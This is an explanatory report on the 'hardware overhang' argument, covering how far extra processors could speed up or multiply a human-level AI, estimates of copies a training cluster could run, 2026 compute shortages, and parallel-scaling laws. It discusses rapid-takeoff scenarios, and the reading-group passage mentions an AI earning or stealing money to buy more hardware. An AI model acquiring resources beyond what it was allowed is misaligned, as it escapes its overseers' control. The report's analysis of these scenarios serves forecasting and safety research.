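# Hardware overhang and speed-up: what extra processors would do for a human-level AI

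## The argument: more processors, a faster mind

A hardware overhang exists when the software for a powerful AI system is developed at a time when there is already enough hardware to run many such systems, or to run one much faster. A human-level AI is a system that does intellectual work about as well as a capable person. Since the 1990s, some forecasters have argued that the human-level stage would be brief, because the system's owners would move it to a bigger computer, where it would think hundreds or thousands of times faster than any person. If these forecasters are right, the change from human-level to vastly superhuman AI could take days or weeks and require no new scientific idea.

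Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers, gives a short version of the argument. That year, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, using what Alexander put at about 0.5 petaflop/s of computing power. He put TaihuLight, the Chinese supercomputer then at the top of the world ranking, at almost 100 petaflop/s. One petaflop/s is 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. The FAQ mistakenly gives it as a trillion (10^12), but this doesn't change the ratio between the two machines, which is about 200. Alexander asked what would happen if Google developed a human-level AI on hardware like AlphaGo's and the Chinese government then transferred the program to TaihuLight.

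Alexander's first answer was that the AI might become smarter. Bigger brains go with greater intelligence, both across species and among people, and evolution seems to have got from chimpanzees to humans largely by adding neurons. He doubted that the AI's IQ would jump from 100 to 20,000, but he didn't rule out 200 or 300. His second answer was that the AI might have the same thoughts two hundred times faster, without becoming more intelligent. An AI as gifted as Einstein that made one revolutionary discovery every five years on the small machine would make forty a year on the large one.

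### What a bigger computer has more of

A processor carries out a program's instructions at a pace set by its clock. Most modern processors contain several cores, units that can each do this independently. TaihuLight ranked so high because it had so many cores. In *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, Feldman (2016) reports 40,960 chips with 260 cores each, more than ten million cores in all, running at a "relatively modest" 1.45 gigahertz, or 1.45 billion ticks a second. Many laptops of the time had faster clocks, so a program that could use only one core would have gained nothing by moving from one of them to TaihuLight.

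How much extra processors help therefore depends on how the work divides. Work is parallel when its pieces can be done independently, as in code-breaking, where a hundred thousand home computers can each try different keys. Work is serial when each step needs the result of the step before. Most jobs mix the two, and the serial part of a job is the share that must be done one step at a time. The speed-up is the time a job takes on one processor divided by the time it takes on many. Alexander's second answer assumes that speed-up grows in proportion to hardware. That requires both the serial part and the communication overhead (the time processors spend exchanging data or waiting for each other) to be negligible.

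TaihuLight's test results show how much that overhead can matter. The world ranking uses the Linpack benchmark, which solves a large, dense system of equations and keeps the cores busy with arithmetic. TaihuLight reached 93 petaflop/s on it, 74 percent of its theoretical peak. A second benchmark, HPCG, solves equations in which most of the coefficients are zero, so the machine spends much of its time fetching scattered data and passing it around. *HPCG Update* (Dongarra, Heroux and Luszczek, 2016) lists TaihuLight at 0.37 petaflop/s, or 0.3 percent of peak. Tianhe-2, with little more than a third of TaihuLight's Linpack score, reached 0.58 petaflop/s on HPCG.

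In Data Center Dynamics' *China's Sunway TaihuLight named world's most powerful computer, uses homegrown tech*, Jack Dongarra blamed slow memory and a modest network between the chips. Each chip could perform 22.4 operations for every byte it fetched from memory, compared with 7.2 for a similar Intel chip, and Dongarra expected many real applications to run "nowhere near the peak performance rate". HPCG is deliberately hard, though. Dongarra and colleagues treat the two benchmarks as extremes, with practical programs somewhere between them, and Feldman mentions two scientific simulations that sustained 30 to 40 petaflop/s. Nobody knows where in that range a human-level AI would fall. AlphaGo's hardware would also have fallen short of its rated speed on a program heavy in communication, so the true ratio between the two machines might be well below 200 or close to it.

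Speed can mean either latency, which is how long one step or answer takes, or throughput, which is how much work a system finishes per second across all its jobs. Petaflop/s measure throughput, but thinking faster requires lower latency, because each thought has to finish sooner. A message between two of TaihuLight's chips took about a microsecond, or about 1,450 clock cycles of a core. Adding another ten thousand chips would have raised the machine's throughput without shortening that delay.

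An AI system also uses computing power in two stages, first in training, which sets the model's internal numbers, and then in inference, which means running the finished model. Training can need far more hardware than inference. According to the technology magazine Verdict, AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that taught itself chess, used 5,000 of Google's tensor processing units, which are accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic), to generate practice games and 64 newer ones to learn from those games. It then played its match on a single machine with four. The chips came from different generations, so the counts do not give an exact ratio, but an organisation that has just trained a system this way has the hardware to run hundreds of copies (separate running instances) of the trained model.

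### From faster processors to more of them

An earlier form of the argument relied on faster processors rather than more of them, so it did not depend on dividing the work. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reasoned that processors would go on improving even if nobody improved the software of a human-level AI. If their speed doubled after eighteen months, the AI would think twice as fast. A few more doublings would give what Bostrom called weak superintelligence, an intellect with about the abilities of a human brain but much faster. This conclusion follows almost directly, because a faster clock, with memory to match, speeds up both serial and parallel work.

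In a postscript of August 2000, Bostrom noted that IBM's planned Blue Gene computer would get its power from massive parallelism rather than dramatically faster processors. He proposed restating Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every year or two, as a claim about how much computing a given sum of money buys. In the same paper, he gives a reason to think parallel hardware would work just as well. Brain-like computation is itself highly parallel, so many moderately fast processors, properly connected, should be enough. This is a good reason to expect that many processors could match a brain, but a weaker one to expect that they could run two hundred times faster than a brain, because signals between the parts would then also have to arrive two hundred times sooner.

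Alexander observed that the top supercomputer of 2016 was a hundred times faster than that of 2006. He supposed that the top machine of 2026 might be a hundred times faster again, which would let the Einstein-level AI make a discovery every few hours. LineShine, in Shenzhen, led the list that TOP500 (2026) published in June, at 2.198 exaflop/s (2,198 petaflop/s). Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that it kept first place in November. Its score is about 24 times TaihuLight's, so by Alexander's arithmetic the AI would make a discovery about every ten hours.

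The source of the factor of 24 matters more than the shortfall. LineShine has about 30 percent more cores than TaihuLight, and they run 7 percent faster, at 1.55 gigahertz. The remaining factor of roughly 17 comes from each core completing more operations in parallel per clock cycle. A strictly serial program would gain very little beyond the 7 percent increase in clock speed.

### Three forms of superintelligence

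Alexander's two answers leave out a third use for spare processors, which is to run more copies of the AI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) covers all three. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, a speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves as it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. The guide compares the three to a baker who improves by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

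The three forms are not interchangeable, at least at first. One person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people at normal speed would find it only a little sooner, when the luckiest of them came across it. According to the guide, collectives are generally at a disadvantage because they need tasks that can be broken into parts, usually have more communication overhead, and have no single member as fast as a comparable speed superintelligence. A fast mind can therefore do whatever a comparable group can do, at least as well. The obvious exception is that groups bring varied knowledge and approaches, though a single fast mind could try different approaches one after another. Bostrom thinks any of the three forms could in time develop the others, so they could eventually reach the same capabilities even though they differ in what they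 can do directly.

Extra hardware might yield any of these forms. If an AI doesn't run faster on more processors, its owner can still run more copies of it and may be able to build a larger model. The argument therefore still holds without a speed-up, but its conclusion becomes one of these outcomes instead of a faster mind.

### The premises

Set out in order, the argument needs the following.

1. Spare hardware exists. When software first reaches human level, someone has, or can quickly get, far more hardware than one copy needs. (Writers use "overhang" in several senses, and they do not all imply this.)
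2. More processors make one mind proportionally faster.
3. Failing that, more processors make the mind more able, or give its owner more minds.
4. Speed, ability or numbers turn into results, such as discoveries, inventions or better AI.

The argument requires the first and last premises and either of the middle two, which support different forecasts. Two hundred copies of an Einstein might also produce forty discoveries a year, but each discovery could still take five years, and the first might not come for years.

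Alexander added a further step that the four premises do not require. He supposed that the fast AI works on AI research and that each breakthrough makes it 10 percent faster. The first breakthrough takes nine days, the next 9/1.1, and the one after that 9/1.1². These intervals add up to 9 × 11, or about a hundred days, so if the work begins on January 1, the number of breakthroughs in theory grows without limit by the middle of April. (Alexander's own calendar is slightly faster, reaching one breakthrough a second on March 29.) He expected some physical limit to end the process. The timing depends heavily on the hardware. Without the initial factor of 200, the first breakthrough would take five years and the whole series 55. The calculation also assumes a constant gain of 10 percent per breakthrough, which is generous if later breakthroughs are harder to find.

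### Hardware in, performance out

AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) considers more generally how a general AI's measurable performance, p, changes when its quantity of hardware, h, grows and its algorithms stay roughly the same. If doubling h doubles p, the relation is linear. If it more than doubles p, the relation is superlinear, and large machines are better value than small ones. In the superlinear case, once hardware costing as much as a human worker performs as well as one, twice that hardware would perform more than twice as well. But people would probably have reached human-level value for money earlier, with some huge machine that cost a thousand times as much as a person and did a thousand times as much.

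The other possibility AI Impacts describes is closer to an overhang. The first roughly human-like software might run on a small amount of hardware, much more cheaply than a person. Its owners could then add hardware immediately, and might get a substantially superhuman system even if the returns on that hardware were mediocre.

The shape of the curve also depends on what p measures. AI Impacts imagines, for illustration, that each doubling of hardware adds twenty IQ points. Measured in IQ, returns are poor, because each further twenty points takes twice as much hardware as the last. But twenty points above the smartest human might be enough to answer questions that thousands of scientists have failed to answer, and the returns measured in discoveries would then be enormous. In Alexander's example, hardware doubles 7.6 times, which at this rate adds about 150 points and puts the AI's IQ between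 his guesses of 200 and 300. The agreement is a coincidence, but the example shows that a two-hundredfold increase can look modest or overwhelming depending on the scale.

The relationship between h and p depends on two rates. The first is how much usable computation an extra processor adds, and TaihuLight's two benchmark scores concern only this rate. The second is how much capability extra computation adds, which comparisons of brain size address. A low rate in either case limits performance, and evidence about one rate is not evidence about the other. AI Impacts writes of the overall function: "We do not know how AGI will scale with marginal hardware." It suggests looking at sources such as existing software, human and animal brains, and tasks that become possible only with more hardware, but says it had not investigated them.

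In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik doubts that the productivity of AIs is proportional to the number of machines, as discussions of fast AI progress commonly assume. Human engineering projects show diminishing returns as they add workers. Computers may divide work better than people do, because they are more uniform and communicate faster, but some overhead will remain, and some tasks may be impossible to divide. Tomasik still counts the speed of digital minds, along with the ease of copying them, as perhaps the strongest argument for a rapid change. His doubt is about what additional machines contribute. He writes that fifty times the hardware would give fifty human-level AIs where there was one. He doesn't estimate the overhead or the share of the work that can't be divided. Even a small indivisible share would matter, because by Amdahl's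 law, the standard formula for parallel speed-up, a job that is 1 percent serial can never run more than a hundred times faster, however many processors it uses.

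## What "hardware overhang" means and how large it might be

"Hardware overhang" is the usual name for the spare hardware in the argument's first premise. But people also use "hardware overhang", "compute overhang" and "computing overhang" for several other situations, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

### One term, several meanings

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) gives the definition closest to what the argument needs, which is that enough hardware already exists to run many powerful AI systems when the software arrives. People can then divert that hardware to the new system, even if it was already in use, so there will probably be a great many powerful AIs soon after the first. Without an overhang, the hardware is still expensive when the software arrives, so powerful AI stays rare for a while.

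Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) explained in *Why We Need Friendly AI* how a hardware surplus might build up. If Moore's law continues while the algorithms for general intelligence prove "fiendishly difficult", hardware gets cheaper with every year of delay. They thought AIs could then quickly outnumber people as copies spread across the available machines, and that they might also run thousands or millions of times faster than human minds.

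In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used hardware to help explain how quickly a human-level AI might become superintelligent, a transition that writers on the subject call takeoff. *Superintelligence 6*, another instalment of the reading-group guide to the book, gives his model:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom thought that hardware might have low recalcitrance, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude by buying more hardware. According to the summary of this view in *Superintelligence 27*, faster hardware progress before takeoff means a larger overhang and a faster takeoff.

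One participant in the reading group doubted that the surplus hardware would still be there when an AI reached human level. Hardware is useful and can partly replace good software, so a project that could buy it cheaply would probably have done so long before then. Another participant suggested that the right algorithm might be so unlike earlier ones that extra hardware was of no use until someone found that algorithm, but pointed out that the sudden jump would then come from the algorithm and need its own explanation. An AI might also earn or steal the money for more hardware, which would matter more to a very small team than to a government project that already had all the hardware it could use.

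In a third sense of the term, the hardware is sufficient and poor algorithms are the obstacle. A better algorithm would let an ordinary machine do what previously took a supercomputer. This doesn't guarantee a surplus in AI Impacts' sense, since even with the improvement there might be only enough hardware to run one system.

In *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher at AI Impacts, proposed a fourth sense, in which there is an overhang to the extent that developers could quickly enlarge the biggest training runs. He thought this the best candidate for a standard definition, but his main advice was to avoid the term or define it every time, because he had seen researchers use several definitions and his friends disagreed when he asked them what it meant. Their most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists.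 Stein-Perlman considers that definition useless, because with arbitrarily good methods one could train a human-level AI on very little hardware. Forecasts depend on how much hardware a laboratory uses and how much more it could use, and a forecaster can't work out either from the world's total supply.

Most people who replied agreed that writers should define the term, but some defended the ideas behind it. One argued that it is important to discuss whether a few easily found insights would let someone build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly what this report calls human-level AI) with far less computation than the largest training runs so far. The commenter conceded that this question is fuzzy, because nobody knows how long such insights take to find. Another listed seven things the term had been useful for discussing, including the chance of a breakthrough by "a couple hackers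 in a garage" and the gap between the computation needed to build a model and the computation needed to run it.

Another reply pointed out that Stein-Perlman's definition has little to do with takeoff, Bostrom's original subject, and proposed splitting the term in two. A pre-AGI overhang exists if someone could invent an algorithm good enough for AGI before developers have enlarged their training runs as far as they quickly can. A post-AGI overhang is the extra intelligence that the first AGI could get from the same computation by improving its own algorithms.

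A company can have an overhang in one of these senses but not the other. Suppose a developer is training a model on every chip it can obtain. It has no overhang in Stein-Perlman's sense, because it cannot quickly enlarge the training run. When training ends, the same chips might run hundreds of thousands of copies of the model, which would be a large overhang in AI Impacts' sense.

### Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop

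The best-known attempt to measure an overhang concerns running better chess algorithms on old computers. In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using 30 processors and 480 purpose-built chess chips. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong user hippke estimated how small a computer could have matched that level of play with a modern program.

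The program was Stockfish 8, one of the strongest classical engines, which search through possible moves without a neural network. To simulate older computers, Hippke limited the number of positions it could search during a game. With a fixed thinking time, a lower limit corresponds to a slower processor. In ten thousand simulated matches, Stockfish 8 played these slower versions of itself and a series of older engines, which served to calibrate the ratings. Hippke then used old benchmark results to convert the limits into millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and MIPS into the approximate year in which desktop computers reached that speed.

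When limited to 68 MIPS, Stockfish 8 played at Kasparov's level, an Elo rating of 2850. (Elo ratings measure playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them.) Intel's 100-megahertz 486, a desktop processor introduced in 1994, ran at 70 MIPS. With the right software, then, an ordinary computer could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. At its widest, the gap between Stockfish 8 and the engines of the time was equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude in computation.

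Hippke put the error in the computation estimates at perhaps 20 percent and certainly below 50, which hardly matters for a factor in the hundreds. A more serious problem is that Hippke gave the slowed-down program the same amount of memory throughout, which may be unrealistic for very old machines. The gap also shrinks on the slower computers of the 386 era, where no algorithm can do much. Hippke expected future chess algorithms to run into diminishing returns on slow machines and guessed that the total gain would stay below three orders of magnitude.

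The result may not carry over to neural networks, which current AI systems depend on. Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, reached about 3000 Elo on a 200-megahertz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 reached the same level with about half the computation. Some older machines could not run the larger networks at all. Hippke took this as a warning that if human-level AI needs a new kind of chip or very large memories, most existing computers will be useless to it, and the overhang will be small until factories have produced enough of the new hardware.

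The experiment also measures the surplus only in hindsight. A reviewer of the post observed that algorithmic progress by definition implies such an overhang, since any improved program makes earlier hardware look underused. Nobody could use the surplus in 1994 because the program didn't exist yet. Chess engines improved over many years, so users received the benefit gradually. Someone would have to find most of the improvements at once to get a sudden jump of a hundredfold or more.

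### How many copies a training cluster could run

Training provides spare hardware without any new algorithm, and two rules of thumb give an estimate of how much. A language model has N parameters, the internal numbers that training sets. It reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains that every active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token, so running the model takes about 2N operations per token. Training takes about 6N per token, because the computer does the same forward calculation and then works back through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward calculation.

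Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. If the cluster finishes in T seconds, it performs 6ND/T operations a second. After training, it can use that capacity to run the model at 2N operations per token:

(6ND / T) / 2N = 3D / T tokens per second

Model size alone does not change the surplus. A model ten times larger needs a cluster ten times larger to train on the same data in the same time, but it also needs ten times the computing power to run. Larger training sets do increase the surplus, and developers usually train larger models on more data.

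Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) by the LessWrong user devrandom. If training on that much text takes 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the same cluster can afterwards generate about 5.8 million tokens a second. That is enough to run 580,000 copies of the model at 10 tokens a second each, which is several times faster than people talk.

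This measures throughput. Each copy still writes 10 tokens a second, and the calculation does not imply that the cluster could instead run one copy 580,000 times faster. A model needs its earlier tokens before it can write the next one, so the speed of a single copy depends on other limits.

The estimate also assumes that the cluster runs the model as efficiently as it trains it, which is usually too generous. During training, the chips process many tokens at once. A running model writes one token at a time, and at each step the chips must fetch its parameters and its stored record of the preceding text from memory. Many users can share one fetch of the parameters, but each needs a separate record. The arithmetic units are therefore idle much of the time while they wait for data.

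Epoch AI modelled this for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, on racks of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Dividing a rack's rated 720 petaflop/s by 2N gives about 11 million tokens a second. Epoch AI's calculation, which it checked against 111 measured runs on similar hardware, gives 400,000 output tokens a second, about 28 times fewer. Much of the difference comes from Epoch AI's assumption that Kimi reads 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. The rest comes from waiting for memory, communication between chips and other inefficiencies. The number of copies would fall by less than a factor of 28, because the formula already allows for chips running below their rated speed in training.

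Longer inputs reduce the output much further. Epoch AI estimated that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens a second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with inputs of 128,000. An AI that spent weeks on a research problem would probably need long inputs to keep track of its material. A fortyfold reduction would cut 580,000 copies to about 15,000.

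On the other hand, a developer has more hardware than its final training run uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between serving customers and research and development. In 2024, research and development took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. Such a company could run more copies than the formula gives if it stopped its experiments and turned away customers, though that would be expensive.

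Most published estimates are similar or somewhat higher. Devrandom started from hardware instead of training data. One Nvidia H100 chip could run the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 at about 2,000 tokens a second in total, and Meta had trained the model on a cluster of about 24,000 of these chips. The cluster could therefore run 1.2 million copies at 40 tokens a second each. That is eight times as many tokens a second as in the 90-day example, and four times as many for each copy. The two methods would agree if the cluster had trained the model in about eleven days.

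Devrandom assumed that the same ratio would hold for a human-level model and supported this with a rough comparison to childhood. Twenty years of sensory input at 10 million bits a second comes to 6 × 10^15 bits, against about 2 × 10^14 in Llama 3's training text. If a human-level AI needed 25 or 30 times as much data, and its developer built a cluster large enough to finish training in the same 90 days, the formula would give 25 or 30 times as many copies. Devrandom also said the overhang would be smaller if a new method needed much smaller training clusters, or if a group of weaker models working together reached human level first, because each group would need more hardware.

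Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a similar figure in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expected that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, given the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. Each instance would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He based the speed on existing models, which could write a page in perhaps 20 seconds. For a 500-word page, that is about 33 tokens a second, close to devrandom's 40. The two estimates therefore describe much the same thing, although devrandom counts each instance as one worker and Amodei's multiplier would make it equivalent to ten or more. The estimates don't establish whether fast writing amounts to fast thinking, or what a million copies could achieve together.

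### Scarce hardware in 2026

Muehlhauser and Bostrom imagined cheap computing power accumulating while researchers looked for the missing algorithms. Instead, companies began selling AI well before it reached human level, and their customers' requests took up the hardware. OpenAI alone serves around a billion people. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other leading models attempted real tasks from the organization's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

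The software developer Steve Newman describes the change in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), published in May. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, chipmakers were already producing close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mostly for video games, and factories could easily switch to versions designed for AI. Newman counts this manufacturing capacity as part of an overhang, together with the world's digital text and the office work that people already did on computers. He writes that the supply of AI computing has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. (He also gives a doubling time of seven months, which would make the increase less than 200-fold over that period, so the growth must have been faster at first or one of the figures is off.)

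Newman found that by the spring of 2026 this surplus had turned into a shortage. AI agents, which can work for hours on a single request, had raised demand faster than factories could raise supply. The price of renting a four-year-old H100 had been falling, as expected for an ageing chip, but then began to rise sharply. Newman cites a forecast that AI would take more than half of the world's production of working-memory chips in 2026 and 69 percent in 2027. The resulting memory shortage was already making laptops and phones more expensive.

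AI companies had not expected this. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, reported that several leading laboratories feared they had spent too little on computing, only months after commentators had worried about a bubble. Amodei said Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth and was seeing eightyfold (Evans, 2026). Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold, though it called its demand figures highly uncertain. In November, it still said that demand for AI chips exceeded supply.

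A hardware shortage does not by itself remove the overhang as AI Impacts defines it, because the definition requires only that people can divert hardware to the new system. A company that trained a human-level model tomorrow could take chips away from its older models and run a great many copies of the new one. It would lose the income from those chips, but a human-level AI might well be worth more.

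The shortage does limit how far the company could go beyond the hardware it already uses. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's total in May 2026 at around 20 million. Even with every AI chip in the world, OpenAI would have had less than twelve times its existing capacity. Waiting for new chips would also be slow. At 3.4-fold growth a year, capacity takes more than four years to increase by a factor of 200, the ratio between the two machines in Alexander's example.

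So the first premise holds if we compare the available hardware with what a single copy needs, provided that a human-level model takes similar hardware to train and run as today's models. It does not hold if it means that there is a large reserve of unused hardware. The reading-group participant who expected developers to use up cheap hardware on the way to human level was largely right. If a human-level model replaces a slightly weaker one on the same chips, the number of copies need not rise, and the size of the change depends on how much more the new model can do.

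### Overhang as an argument against a pause

In AI policy debates, people usually cite overhang as a reason not to pause AI development. Jeffrey Heninger explains the reasoning in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). Suppose governments ban all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lift the ban completely. Hardware improves in the meantime, so developers can immediately train much larger models, and capabilities jump to where they would have been without the ban. Society and safety researchers then have less time to adjust to each advance than if progress had been steady. *How to think about slowing AI* makes this case against a short moratorium in the United States, predicting that the moratorium would delay dangerous AI slightly and then speed up progress at a stage when time is more valuable.

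This argument relies on Stein-Perlman's sense of the term, the room to enlarge training runs. The number of copies a cluster can run after training does not directly affect the argument.

Stein-Perlman thought that people often greatly overstate the argument. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), he points out that it holds only if the restriction ends suddenly or developers find a way around it, and if they can then catch up with the earlier trend instead of resuming at the old rate. He expected them to catch up only partly. Developers learn from each training run how to do the next, so a very large run would go better for a company that had completed one a tenth of the size a year earlier. AI products also bring in money, talent and data for further work, and a pause would interrupt all three. Some ways of slowing AI, such as making computation more expensive, would not create an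 overhang.

Heninger looked for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from a database of 135 entries and from 21 case studies. He wanted cases where an outside event stopped a technology's progress while its main input kept improving, and rapid catch-up followed. The closest match was the land speed record. The war stopped progress in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and two years of very fast progress followed, though not quite enough to regain the old trend. Optical cables showed a clearer pause and recovery, but the cause was technical, because the next generation needed three design changes at once.

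Heninger concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban, if the ban ended at all. Governments seldom repeal regulations completely, and investors and students avoid a field that might be banned again. A reader of AI Impacts objected that most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computation, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

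That depends on who buys the chips. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that a pause would reduce investment in chip design, chip production and supporting infrastructure, as well as in AI research, and that much of this work has to happen in sequence and would still take years afterwards. A commenter replied that if three new generations of graphics processors appeared during a three-year pause, each four times better than the last, a given sum would buy 64 times as much computation at the end. This assumes that the fourfold gains would continue without the AI industry's money, which was more plausible when most graphics processors were used for games than in 2026, when AI was on course to take most of the world's memory production as well.

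Some people with the same concern have argued for the opposite policy of advancing AI as fast as possible, so that the most capable systems always need most of the available hardware. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this. It argues that an AI that occupied much of the world's hardware might discover algorithms efficient enough to run a thousand better AIs on the same hardware. And if the hardware is needed for training, it becomes available once training ends, however fast the developers got there. The supplement adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly and then set about building far more computing hardware, which would enlarge any overhang that his company's models did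 not use up.

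## Why a thousand processors are not a thousand times faster

The argument's second premise is that more processors make one mind proportionally faster. In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl explained at a computing conference why this fails for most programs. Some steps are serial, meaning they must run one after another, and extra processors don't speed them up. As extra processors shorten the rest of the work, the serial steps take up a growing share of the time.

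### Amdahl's law

Suppose that a job takes one hour on one processor, and that for a share p of that hour the processor does work that would divide perfectly among several processors. The serial part is the remaining share, 1 − p. With N processors, the divisible work takes p/N hours and the serial part still takes 1 − p hours, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

When N is very large, p/N is close to zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p).

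| Serial part | 200 processors | 1,000 processors | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (p = 0.95) | 18 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1% (p = 0.99) | 67 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% (p = 0.999) | 167 | 500 | 1,000 |

Alexander's 200-fold increase took his Einstein-level AI from one discovery every five years to one every nine days. If 1 percent of the AI's work were serial, it would make a discovery every 27 days, and if 5 percent were, every 100 days. Those gains are still large, so a small serial part weakens Alexander's conclusion but doesn't overturn it. But if half of the work were serial, extra processors could at most halve the five years.

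The more processors a machine has, the less serial work it takes to halve the speed-up. A serial part of 0.5 percent is enough on 200 processors, and 0.1 percent is enough on 1,000.

The speed-up also depends on the starting machine. AlphaGo's hardware already contained many processors, so N in this example counts machines of that size, and the serial part is the share of running time that serial steps take on one such machine. Suppose serial steps take 0.1 percent of a program's running time on a single processor. On 100 processors, the divisible work takes a hundredth of the time it did, so the serial steps take 9 percent of the total. Moving the program from there to a machine 200 times larger would make it only about ten times faster.

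### Gustafson's reply

In 1988, John Gustafson objected that people with bigger computers usually use them for bigger problems. A weather service that gets a computer 200 times as powerful will usually divide the atmosphere into smaller cells and produce a better forecast in the same time, rather than run its old forecast faster.

Gustafson therefore started from the large machine. Suppose that a job keeps N processors busy for one hour, and that serial steps fill a share s of that hour. A single processor would need s hours for the serial steps and N(1 − s) hours for everything else, so

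scaled speed-up = s + N(1 − s)

With 200 processors, this gives a speed-up of 198 if s is 1 percent and 190 if s is 5 percent. The speed-up has no ceiling, and each added processor contributes almost as much as the one before.

The two laws are consistent. The job in the 1 percent example would take 198 hours on one processor, and its serial steps would take only 0.01 hours, or 0.005 percent of the total. For a serial part that small, Amdahl's formula also gives a speed-up of 198. Gustafson observed that in many jobs, the divisible work grows with the size of the problem and the serial work hardly does. This isn't true of every large job. Smaller cells in a weather model usually require shorter time steps, and each time step needs the result of the last, so a finer forecast also has a longer serial part.

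Engineers call it "weak scaling" when the job grows with the machine and "strong scaling" when a larger machine runs the same job. Weak scaling is enough for an owner who wants more work done, such as answers to 200 separate research questions. An owner who wants one particular thought sooner needs strong scaling, where the job's size is fixed and Amdahl's formula applies.

The owner could use the extra processors to put more computation into each thought, for example by having the AI explore more approaches before it answers. That might well produce a better answer, but it would take as long as before. Gustafson's law therefore supports the argument's third premise, that extra processors yield more minds or more able ones, but not the second.

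### When coordination makes a machine slower

Both formulas assume that extra processors cause no extra work. In practice, communication overhead tends to grow with the number of processors. The performance analyst Neil Gunther allowed for it in what he called the universal scalability law:

speed-up = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

The coefficient a represents waiting for something that only one processor can use at a time. The coefficient b represents the overhead of keeping every processor consistent with every other. There are N(N − 1) such pairings, so this overhead grows with the square of N and eventually outweighs what the new processors contribute. If b is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's, with a as the serial part.

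If 1 percent of the work is serial (a = 0.01) and the coordination overhead is tiny (b = 0.00001), 200 processors give a speed-up of 59, not much below the 67 from Amdahl's law. The speed-up peaks at about 61 with around 315 processors. It then falls to 48 with a thousand processors, about half of what Amdahl's law gives, and to 9 with ten thousand.

These coefficients are only illustrations. Engineers estimate a and b by running a particular program on machines of several sizes, and small errors in b make a large difference at high N. Good design can keep b close to zero. For example, if 1,000 processors need to add up their results, they can add in pairs, then add the pairs' totals in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds without every processor having to contact every other. An actual slowdown therefore usually means that someone has used too many processors for the job or connected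 them badly. Programmers do run into slowdowns, though, and an AI moved in a hurry to a computer 200 times larger might too.

### The longest chain of dependent steps

Amdahl's law sorts work into two kinds, serial and perfectly divisible. A more exact method is to list a job's steps and note which steps need the results of which others. Let W be the total number of steps and D the number in the longest chain in which each step needs the one before. If every step takes one unit of time, N processors need at least W/N units, because each can do only one step at a time, and at least D units, because the steps in the chain must be done in order. The speed-up over one processor can therefore never exceed W/D.

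If no processor sits idle while a step is ready for it, the job also takes at most W/N + D units. Ignoring communication overhead, W and D therefore determine the running time to within a factor of two.

Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, or 1,023 units of time on one processor. If 512 processors add the numbers in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, they can finish in ten units. That is about 102 times faster, and any additional processors would be idle.

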